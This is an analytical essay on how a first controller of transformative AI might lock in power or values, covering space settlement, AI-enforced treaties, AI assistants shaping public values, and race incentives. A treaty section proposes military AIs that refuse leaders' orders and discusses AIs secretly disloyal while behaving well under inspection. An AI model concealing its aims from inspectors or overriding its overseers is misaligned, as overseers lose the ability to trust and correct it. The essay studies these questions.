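| Cost of attack relative to defence (k) | Smallest share that is safe from everyone else combined |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

If attacking takes as many resources as defending, only a power with more than half of all resources is safe. If attacking takes 100 times as many, dozens of powers could each be safe and run their own territory however they liked. Growing faster would also stop giving an advantage once all the territory had been claimed, except to a power that found ways to get much more out of what it already had.

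Past periods of defence-dominance have all ended. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until someone invented a way to overcome them. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who could remain hunter-gatherers until farming peoples built ships that could reach them.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that this cycle could stop at technological maturity, the point at which people have invented almost everything they ever will. If defenders had the advantage then, no later weapon could remove it. But nobody knows which side the final technology will favour, and a weaker power would have to survive every earlier stage. Assadi adds that people might also have to give up consumption for a very long time to secure a position only their distant successors would enjoy.

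### Claiming the stars

MacAskill thinks that widespread space settlement could plausibly lead to permanent defence-dominance. He also thinks such settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. The senders could therefore claim a star before deciding what to do with it.

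The best-known calculation of this kind is by Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*. They found that about six hours of the sun's energy would be enough to start colonising the entire reachable universe, and they call the energy and resources required "modest" for a civilisation that spans a star system. But humanity would take about 13 billion years to use that much energy at its current rate. The plan first requires a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors around the sun that captures most of its light, which Armstrong and Sandberg think self-replicating machines could build. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) also treats intergalactic settlement as feasible, but adds that new discoveries in physics or cosmology could dramatically change this assessment.

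The first few claims would need much less energy. A one-kilogram probe moving at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10^16 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity uses in 12 minutes. Even if the launcher wasted 99% of its energy, a launch would use only about 20 hours' worth. The probe would also have to slow down when it arrived, and nobody knows how to fit a self-building factory into a kilogram. But if AI solved those problems, many countries and perhaps some companies could send probes.

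The timing of the first allocation of the stars could matter a great deal. Suppose the world auctions them while the leading country holds 60% of all wealth. That country could buy about 60% of the stars and keep them indefinitely, even if its share of wealth on Earth fell back to 30% within 20 years. If the auction were held after that fall, the country could buy only about 30%.

If the stars go to whoever arrives first, having faster probes may matter more than launching early. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay that warns against early settlement, points out that later missions could overtake the first ones. Suppose one power launches probes at 50% of the speed of light, and a rival launches five years later at 60%. The rival's probes catch up after 25 years of flight, 15 light years from Earth, and are then first to reach every star in the galaxy except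 the few dozen nearest ones. Early probes are harder to overtake the closer their speed is to that of light. Once probes reached the highest practical speed, even a short head start could secure almost all the stars.

### Whether weapons in space would favour attack

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has analysed a hypothetical war between two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies, both with fully mature technology. Wiblin, who presents the analysis for 80,000 Hours, reports that a well-prepared defender would have a large advantage.

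The attacker's most frightening weapon would be a laser powered by stars across its galaxy. At about 10^35 watts, it could blow the Earth apart in roughly a millisecond, without warning. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but his own figures give a millisecond.) However, the attacker has to aim at where it last saw the target, and a defender could spread its population across billions of habitats that keep changing course at random.

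Projectiles launched at close to the speed of light could steer towards a moving habitat. But they would arrive later than the light from their launch, so the defender might see them coming, and it would only have to nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion ships would do worst, because they would have to slow down on arrival and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

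All of this depends on distance, and powers from Earth would probably fight across much shorter distances than the one between two galaxies.

| | Neighbouring galaxies (2.5 million light years) | Neighbouring stars (4 light years) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's aiming information when its laser arrives | 5 million years | 8 years |
| Longest possible warning of a projectile at 90% of the speed of light | about 280,000 years | about 5 months |

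Eight years is still long enough for a habitat to dodge a laser. If it changed its speed by one metre per second, slower than walking pace, just after the attacker saw it, it would be about 250,000 kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived, or about 20 times the width of the Earth. Planets and Dyson spheres can't dodge this way. Millidge thinks defenders would keep an advantage over such distances, but a smaller one.

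Distance wouldn't protect anyone on Earth. Wiblin stresses that a civilisation on a single planet is extremely vulnerable, because anybody can predict where the planet will be. Even for Earth's orbit today, military writers disagree about whether attackers have the advantage. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that they do, because of better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, thinks this view is mistaken and is driving states into a needless arms race.

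Both are writing about the military use of space today, so their arguments have little bearing on war between star systems. They are more relevant to the start of settlement, because launchers and solar collectors near Earth would probably be as exposed as satellites are. If one power began claiming stars without its rivals' consent, the rivals might destroy its launchers before it had sent many probes. Defence-dominance among the stars could preserve an existing division of territory, but it wouldn't protect the powers while they were still dividing it.

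*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that attackers will eventually win. People took thousands of years to build today's countries, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. A self-replicating probe might study a defence and redesign itself to defeat it. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. The essay gives a 50% chance that vacuum decay is physically possible.

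If it is, settling more stars would add to the danger, because every independent civilisation might set it off. If there were 100 million settled star systems, each with a one in a billion chance of doing so per century, we would expect it to happen about once every thousand years.

The essay acknowledges that few people share its view that attackers would have the advantage, and its author has since come to think that basic physics favours defenders. The point about vacuum decay doesn't depend on that view, though. A vacuum decay weapon couldn't be used to capture a star system, because it would destroy the attacker's territory too. It would end everyone's say over the future, including the attacker's.

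The ability to destroy the galaxy could also give weak powers a lot of influence. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but Assadi points out that its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of the South's political influence. A small power with that ability might demand a say well beyond its share of the stars. Everyone else would then have a strong reason to agree on rules early and to check that others follow them.

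### Treaties enforced by AI

People can cooperate without a government above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places, and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements about military power are harder to keep, because a country that cheats might become too strong to punish. Assadi gives the example of two countries that both believe the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid war if the first country received 60% of whatever is in dispute. But those resources would make it stronger, and it might come back with new demands. If it can't commit to making no further demands, its rival may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

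One partial solution is for each country to hand over a large deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Researchers have proposed this for environmental treaties. It wouldn't work well for a treaty about world power, because a country that could take control of the world by cheating would willingly give up its deposit.

AI might provide a better solution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that powers with different values could jointly design AI systems with the goal of upholding a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes a version in which each country keeps its own forces, but every military and police AI in both countries is loyal to the treaty. If a president ordered an attack that broke the treaty, the military AIs would refuse, so each country would need to trust the other's AIs but not its leaders.

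To trust those machines, each side would have to verify that the other side's AI systems really had the treaty as their goal and weren't just behaving well during inspections. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's aims from its weights. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the systems they examined were the ones in use, that nobody could secretly replace them later, and that the other side had no hidden army or factory.

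Random checks would help with some of this. If a country had 10,000 military AI systems and 1% of them were secretly disloyal to the treaty, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one disloyal system. If only five were disloyal, the chance would fall to about 14%. Checks on declared systems also could not reveal an undeclared one, however many were done.

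Building the enforcers together would create further opportunities to cheat. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software was supposed to check that an object was a nuclear warhead before a country got credit for dismantling it. Contestants tried to hide a flaw in the code that expert judges wouldn't notice. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real warhead, so a country could have pretended to disarm. Large neural networks are much harder to read than ordinary programs, and Assadi isn't convinced that advanced AI systems will be able to prove their intentions to one another.

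The easier it is to attack, the better verification has to be. If a few hidden weapons could disable a rival, inspectors would have to find every one. If attack cost 100 times as much as defence, a country could tolerate a good deal of cheating because a small secret force would achieve nothing. Strong coordination is therefore probably more likely if defence has some advantage, even one too small to keep everyone safe without a treaty.

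A treaty could fix a compromise as firmly as a dictator could fix a doctrine. Its enforcers could preserve their goals with the same methods, such as stored copies and frequent resets, whether those goals came from one person or from a negotiation. A treaty might even be harder to change. A dictator who has a change of heart can order a new policy unless the machines were built to refuse, but if amending a treaty requires everyone's consent, any one party can block a change. If each party independently had a 10% chance of supporting a particular amendment in a given century, the chance of adopting it would be 10% with one ruler, 1% with two powers, and 1 in 100,000 with five.

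This is dangerous as well as attractive, because the negotiators could lock in a mistake that most of their successors would want to undo. They could avoid this by giving the treaty an end date or an easier amendment procedure. MacAskill expects both sides to want some treaties of this kind, to avoid the damage from war and economic conflict, but he doesn't think all of them would have to last forever.

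### What being first would buy

A leader that couldn't dominate a rival could still use its lead to get a better deal. Suppose it had a 70% chance of winning a war for everything, and the war would destroy 20% of what they were fighting over. On average, war would leave the leader with 56% of the original total (70% of the remaining 80%) and its rival with 24%. Both would therefore do better on average with any peaceful division that gave the leader between 56% and 76%. If the two were equally strong, the same calculation would give each side between 40% and 60%. If they settled on the midpoint of the range in each case, the lead would raise the leader's share from 50% to 66%.

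The leader might gain more than this by shaping the rules, for example by insisting on an early auction of the stars while it was still the richest bidder. It might get nearly everything if it could launch probes that were fast enough before anyone could respond. But that would require a lead large enough to stop its rivals from destroying its launchers or threatening it at home, and with such a lead it would already be close to dominating them.

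Without such a lead, the runner-up in the example would keep 34%. If defence-dominance or a verified treaty then preserved that division, the runner-up's values would last as long as the winner's.

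## How AI could fix or shift the values of the wider population

Even if a treaty keeps a territory's rulers and borders the same, the people there might come to want quite different things within a few generations. AI could speed up such changes or hold them back if most people got their information and advice from a few models. Whoever controlled those models might shape a population's values without conquering anyone or passing a law.

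### How values change without anyone deciding

Children learn values from parents and teachers, and adults copy people they admire. A young man who imitates the most successful farmer in his village may adopt the farmer's religion along with his ploughing methods, without knowing which of the two made the farmer rich. Habits and beliefs become more common when people copy them more often. This process, called cultural evolution, can change what a society values even if nobody intends it to. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens compares one part of it to natural selection, but argues that selection isn't necessary to explain how practices come to suit people's circumstances.

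The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that humanity has never really controlled its own future. Like Assadi, he gives the example of farming, which spread without anyone choosing it for the whole species. He thinks no generation can choose the future while competition is strong or values drift at random. If so, AI can't take away people's control of the future, because they never had it, but it might deprive them of a rare chance to gain it.

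Garfinkel thinks technology has changed societies more than random drift in values has. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC. Another participant in the discussion replied that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China, where the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can matter and last for centuries, but he did not agree that they outweigh technology over the longest periods. If he is right, a ruler who halted technological progress would also remove the main cause of past changes in values. Garfinkel adds that random drift might matter more if selection became much weaker.

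### The loop between people and models

Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from. Models also influence people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. This influence can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. In another experiment, by Costello and colleagues, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

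Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worry that AI models and their users could reinforce each other's opinions. If most of a model's users lean towards some opinion, the model learns it from them and repeats it. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model then learns from their greater confidence, so both users and models count the same evidence twice.

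In their mathematical model, n people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The people make noisy observations, and in each round they also learn the AI's estimate, which it has built from theirs. Let h be the weight each person gives the AI's estimate relative to their own evidence, and m the weight the AI gives each person's. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

n × m × h > 1.

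Below this threshold, the echo fades and everyone approaches the truth, but above it, the echo grows faster than evidence accumulates. If each trip round the loop strengthens the echo by 10%, the echo is about 14,000 times as strong after 100 trips, while 100 rounds of observation give only 100 times as much evidence as one.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. But they note that people tend to give each person less weight as a group grows, and an AI system might do the same. If it averaged its users, giving each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the group would cross the threshold only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. The model also assumes that nobody ever realises the AI is repeating them.

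The researchers then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played the people. Each started with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics the group converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some convergence was likely, because the simulated people had nothing else to learn from and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. It is more surprising that they converged near an extreme instead of in the middle, but that may be a quirk of the model.

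Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts related to morality, politics or religion were in people's messages. Variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

The results were more consistent around model updates. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

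Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why these drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. A new version might have been better at certain tasks, so people used it for those more often. The measure also records what people write about, not what they think. Someone who asks about abortion every week hasn't necessarily changed their mind about it.

### When AI slows changing norms

Tomašev and colleagues study a simulated society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Their model keeps track of three things:

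- each person's values;
- the assistant's picture of those values, which it updates as it gets to know the person;
- the values that would serve the person best in current conditions, which change over time.

People's values change through random exploration, the views of their social contacts, what they learn from current conditions, and the influence of their AI assistant. The assistant's picture of its user's values is always a little out of date, so even a faithful assistant pulls the user back towards what they used to value.

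If conditions change at a steady rate, the delay before a person's values catch up is

(1/w) × (1 + a/u),

where w is how quickly people learn from current conditions, a is how strongly the assistant influences them, and u is how quickly it updates its picture. The table uses the paper's default settings for w and a (0.05 and 0.1) and varies the rest.

| The assistant | Delay in the person's values |
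|---|---|
| Has no influence | 20 steps |
| Updates its picture by 10% a step (the default) | 40 steps |
| Updates by 10% a step and controls half of what the person sees of the world | 90 steps |
| Updates by 1% a step | 220 steps |
| Updates by 10% a step and controls 90% of what the person sees | 490 steps |
| Never updates | Grows without end |

In every row but the last, values eventually change as fast as conditions do, after a delay. If the assistant never updates, values change at a third of that pace. They freeze only if people learn about the world entirely through the assistant, which then shows them only its picture of their own values.

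People might not notice that they had fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues assume that users abandon an assistant when it misunderstands them, but not when user and assistant are both out of touch with the world. They call this a "trust trap". A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape because users can't tell that its picture of them is out of date.

In one simulation, conditions changed suddenly and people with very influential assistants seemed to get stuck in their old values. But the simulation ended 120 steps after the change, and its equations imply that the assistants greatly delayed the adjustment without preventing it. With the other settings at their defaults, the remaining gap would shrink by about 63% every 128 steps, compared with every 46 steps for people with less influential assistants.

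The delay gets worse if society's norms depend partly on what people already think. Suppose institutions respond to public opinion as quickly as people learn from current conditions. Without AI, norms then change at 50% of the pace of outside events. That falls to 33% with the default assistant and 8% with one that updates a tenth as fast. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should loosen their influence and update faster when a person's values no longer fit that person's circumstances. But someone would have to decide what counts as a poor fit, and would gain a good deal of say over everyone else's values. The model also treats every change in conditions as one people should follow, though they acknowledge that attachment to old values could protect a society from harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights.

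### Values that a developer sets

Companies train their AI assistants on values the company chooses, as well as aligning them with individual users, and Tomašev and colleagues add this to an extended version of the model. Two groups might live in circumstances that favour opposite values, at +1 and −1, while the developer's values lie at 0. If assistants give the developer's values the same weight as the user's, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the model's default settings, even if they never meet.

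An assistant whose values are fixed by its developer keeps pulling users towards those values, whereas the pull of an assistant that learns only from its user fades. A first controller could therefore have a lasting influence on popular values, but only while it controlled the assistants. If another company took over and chose different values, the population would gradually move towards those.

Competition would limit this influence too. Under the paper's formula, people use an assistant about 82% of the time if the gap between its values and theirs is 0.2, but less than 1% of the time if the gap is 1. In the equations for how values change, however, the assistant's influence is constant. A developer with rivals could probably only nudge people towards values they nearly held already, whereas one that had eliminated its rivals could push much harder.

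### Successors designed to agree

A population's values can also change when its membership changes. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill writes that he expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences as well. If a million AI citizens doubled in number every year, they would outnumber eight billion people after 13 years, and the typical citizen's values could be completely different even if no human had changed their mind.

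Something similar happens on a small scale in companies. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Rutt recalls taking over a company of about 110 people whose culture had gone bad. Only ten were still there a year later.

MacAskill thinks that citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would be much more likely to support the regime, because somebody would have designed them to. The dictator wouldn't need to spy on them or threaten them. This differs from how people tend to imagine a dictatorship, with most citizens secretly hating the regime.

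A society could fix its values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones start with better views. MacAskill thinks moral progress might work similarly. If each generation designed the next to share its moral views, that source of progress would disappear, even if every parent meant well. Social pressure could also lead adults who were able to edit their own minds to make themselves permanently unable to consider views their community found repugnant.

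Fixing a population's values by design depends on designing minds far more precisely than anyone can now. Developers have already changed models' political views by accident while training them to follow instructions. Rare failures might not matter much. If the design failed in one case in a million, a population of ten billion would contain 10,000 dissidents, who could probably do little against a regime with loyal machines. But a flaw in the design itself could affect everyone at once, and a regime that had given up surveillance might not notice in time.

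### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson thinks values tend to drift when nothing selects among them. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay suited to their circumstances only if there are many of them and the ones that go wrong disappear. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often wiped out those that made serious mistakes. Today, he says, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures rarely disappear. Meanwhile, the world changes faster, and people admire activists who push for new norms.

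He calls the result cultural drift, which he defines in his interview with The Jim Rutt Show as change that comes neither from selection nor from a response that evolved earlier. His small-scale example is again companies, whose cultures usually get worse over time even though managers can fire people and have a lot of money at stake.

Hanson finds falling fertility the most plausible symptom of cultural drift in society at large. One could object that he judges a culture by whether it survives and grows, while many people would accept a smaller population in exchange for values they prefer. He answers that shrinking groups eventually vanish, along with their values. He expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who double every 20 years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of one million would reach a billion in 200 years. He thinks these groups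 would also start to drift once they became rich and secure.

AI could add to the problem by making people more alike. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modelled people who try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Copiers usually fall short of the original, but a few get lucky and surpass it, and the next generation copies them. People who let AI do most of the work made half the usual errors but also varied half as much. They did better at first, but a population that used AI only for advice overtook them after 18 generations.

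Heavy use still spread, because each person gained from it even though the group lost. Lighter use could win only when people learned mostly within their own group, so that groups competed with each other. The model is about skills, but the same could apply to values if useful new norms come from people who think in unusual ways.

Hanson considers whether AI systems would escape cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects them to face much stronger selection than people do, but worries that strict human control would stop them from forming cultures of their own. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is more hopeful that people will let market competition shape AI, unless they come to love or hate it too much.

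Drift would wear away a first controller's influence over popular values unless something kept pulling those values back. Suppose average opinion on some question moves one unit a year in a random direction. It will typically be about 10 units from where it started after a century, and about 1,000 units away after a million years. Now suppose everyone also has an AI adviser with fixed values, and the advisers move opinion 1% of the way back to its starting point each year. The typical distance then levels off at about seven units. Even a weak influence could therefore last, as long as people kept listening to the advisers and the advisers' own values didn't drift.

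### When popular values matter

Popular values constrain a government that depends on people for soldiers, taxes, work or votes. If a government relied on machines it controls instead, popular values could change a great deal without affecting it.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud argued in a 2025 interview with Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, because economies and governments would no longer need people. He also argued that AI systems would increasingly shape culture by communicating with one another.

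Tomašev and colleagues' equations show how that last process might work. Take two people with opposite values who never meet, and suppose their assistants learn from each other as quickly as from their users. If the users' values don't change, each assistant's values end up two thirds of the way from its user's values to the midpoint between the two users. If the assistants then make most of the decisions, the outcome will reflect a compromise that neither person agreed to.

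If whoever first controlled transformative AI chose to build democratic institutions, popular values would still matter. If AI systems then carried out whatever voters wanted, influencing voters would become one of the main ways to influence the future. A leader who couldn't abolish elections might gain the same control by choosing the values of the AI assistants that voters consulted, or by designing new voters.

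People's values before anyone takes control could matter even if the new ruler later ignores the public. A future dictator will have grown up in some culture, and the AI systems that serve the new regime will have learned from text that ordinary people wrote, so popular values could influence both. If those values changed a century later, the change might have no effect.

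## How the duration of control sets what is at stake in being first

A country that comes second in the race for transformative AI might lose almost everything it cares about, or very little. It loses a lot only if three conditions hold: the winner's control lasts for much of the period the country cares about, the loser can't keep a share of control or get the same technology a year later, and the contenders want different things. If two countries would both use their victory to cure diseases everywhere and then hand over power, it matters little which one wins.

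Multiplying the three factors together gives a rough estimate of how much depends on who wins. Suppose the winner can expect to be in control for 63% of the next century and to take 80% of what is at stake, and that the loser would regard half of that as wasted. Then about 25% of the value of the century depends on who wins. If any of the three factors is close to zero, being first is worth little as a positional good, even if the other two are high.

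### How much of the future a winner can expect

With a constant hazard rate h, averaging the survival chance e^(−ht) over a future of T years gives the share of that future the winner can expect to control:

(1 − e^(−hT))/(hT).

The table uses a hazard rate of 1% a year. The last column adds a 5% chance that the winner's control is permanent.

| Length of future | Expected share | Expected share with a 5% chance of permanence |
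|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 86% | 87% |
| 100 years | 63% | 65% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 14.5% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.01% | 5% |

The chance that control is permanent hardly affects the winner's expected share of control over 30 years, but it makes that share about 500 times as large over a million years. For someone who cares equally about all million years, one more percentage point of permanence matters as much as adding about 10,500 years to the average life of a temporary regime, so it makes little difference to them whether a typical winner would last 50 years or 500. The chance that a winner could keep extending its time in power indefinitely matters far more, and nobody has a well-founded figure for it.

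Most politicians and investors care more about the near future than the distant future. If someone discounts the future at a rate of r a year, the winner's expected share of what that person cares about is r/(r + h). Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing AI companies with a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. At that rate, control with a hazard rate h of 1% a year is worth 75% of permanent control, and a 5% chance of permanence raises the figure only to 76%.

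So a president who became convinced that no regime lasts forever would still think being first was very valuable. It would be worth much less only if control were likely to be very brief. Control that lasted one year on average would be worth about 3% of permanent control at the same discount rate.

### What the loser keeps

In these figures, everything after the winner's fall counts as equally good for both sides. If the loser is likely to get the next turn, being first is worth less. Suppose two rivals alternate in power, and whoever is in power has a 1% chance of losing it each year. The side that goes first can expect to rule for about 72% of the first century, and the other side for 28%. The difference is 43 percentage points, compared with 63 if the loser never gets a turn. Over much longer periods, taking turns halves the advantage of going first.

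Researchers disagree about how much the winner of an AI race could keep from everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to AGI as strictly winner-takes-all, with the loser in effect giving up its sovereignty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) warns that even a decisive lead may be temporary, because rivals can steal the technology, discover it independently or get it as it spreads. The short lags between public models at the end of 2026 favour the second view for now, though they are weak evidence about a company that stopped selling its best models. A balance of power or a treaty could also leave the runner-up with a lasting share.

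### How much risk a race is worth

Suppose the future is worth 1 to a country if it wins safely, 1 − m if its rival wins safely, and nothing if there is a catastrophe. Then m is the part of the future's value that depends on who wins. If the country takes its time, it has a 50% chance of winning, and the future is worth 1 − 0.5m on average. Racing raises its chance to 60% but adds a risk r of catastrophe, which makes the future worth (1 − r)(1 − 0.4m). Racing therefore pays only if

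r < 0.1m/(1 − 0.4m).

| Part of value that depends on who wins (m) | Largest added risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.2% |

The earlier example, in which 25% of the next century's value depended on who won, gives a limit of 2.8%. Over a million years, under the same assumptions and with a 5% chance of permanence, only about 2% of the value depends on who wins, and the limit falls to 0.2%. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore be much less willing to gamble than someone who cares about this century, unless they think permanent control is quite likely.

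Two countries can each have reason to race even when both would prefer that neither did. Suppose m is 0.9 and each country that races adds an independent 5% risk of catastrophe. If both hold back, the future is worth 0.55 to each. If only one races, it gets 0.61 and the other gets 0.44. If both race, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but the added risk lowers the future's value to 0.50 for each. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. If m is 0.1 instead, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

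Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached a similar result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where enmity, e, plays the same role as m. A team gets 1 if it builds AI safely and 1 − e if another team does so first. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. Teams differ in capability by up to μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

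Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, and one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% when e is 1, 50% when e is 0.5, and zero when e is 0.25 or less. A belief that the winner's advantage would soon pass could therefore make the race much safer, if it lowered e for the teams involved.

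Enmity (e) matters in close races too. If teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2, it takes a 75% risk of disaster when e is 0.8 and no risk when e is 0.2. These percentages come from a very simple model and aren't forecasts.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the same idea to two countries that can either race or pause. If a country loses the race but the outcome is safe, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. They find that a smaller W makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, and that countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive. In some cases both countries would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other will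 race, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the calculation above, a country would accept that much risk for a ten-point better chance of winning only if m were above about 0.94. They also allow for a catastrophe being worse than total defeat. If a catastrophe counts as −1 instead of 0, the highest risk a country would accept at m = 0.9 falls from 14% to 5.5%.

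Officials may take bigger risks than this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. Accepting a 10% risk for a ten-point gain would make sense only if m were above about 0.7. A leader who cares mainly about the next few decades and sees a rival's victory as a disaster could plausibly put m that high.

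Companies can also have strong reasons to race for a prize that nobody expects to last. In Gan's model, three AI companies compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk from 75% to about 4%.

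Removing the contest for leadership closes more than 90% of that gap in risk, even if each company still ignores the danger it creates for the others. The contest accounts for less of the gap if one removes this disregard for others first, and less again if the danger is lower to begin with. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Part of this result comes from the assumptions, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at an assumed speed.

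In Gan's model, companies would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if they all published their research immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Publishing would make the prize less exclusive without changing how long anyone's control lasted. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

People may also race for reasons that have little to do with the size of the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum private risk was 90%, and they chose it more often when they were behind. Nothing permanent was at stake, which suggests that convincing contenders that a lead is temporary might not be enough to make them careful.

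### Whether different winners would want the same things

It would matter little who gained permanent, exclusive control if every likely winner ended up wanting the same future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines a strong form of this idea, that under good conditions most people with power would work out what makes the future good and then try to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read early drafts thought even a global dictator might do this.

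There is a reasonable case that different winners would end up pursuing similar goals. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom, and many of their moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different effects. Superintelligent advisers could settle many of these factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. A winner would also be enormously rich. Once they had everything they wanted for themselves, they might spend most of their money on doing good, even if they had only a weak wish to do so.

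Moorhouse and MacAskill think these arguments have some force but fall well short of making convergence likely. Health and wealth help with almost any goal, so agreement about them doesn't show what people would want once everybody had plenty. One person might then want lives of pure bliss, and another might want people to get what they prefer, even if it made them less happy. They add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move far apart, just as two walkers who set out from the same place will be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

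Social pressure can also make people seem to agree more than they would if left alone. After intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation in 1890, and the church gave up polygamy. Somebody who controlled the world would face no such pressure.

Great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, but they give away only about $50 billion a year. A ruler who controls a galaxy might want a second one, or more monuments than a rival has. Similar tastes wouldn't help in that case, because two rulers who each want every planet named after themselves would each hate to see the other win.

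Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth could be so strange that they wouldn't want to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, there is no obvious reason for people with different starting points to reach the same view. Two people could both decide to maximise happiness and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

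Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would converge on the right view, and precisely enough to achieve most of what is possible. That is a stricter test than the question of who wins requires. For m to be small, the contenders need only converge with each other, even if they all converge on the same mistake. Someone who would be content with any peaceful and prosperous future might also care little about who wins, even if the contenders never agreed. But m stays high for someone who thinks that small differences in aims would eventually waste most of the universe's resources.

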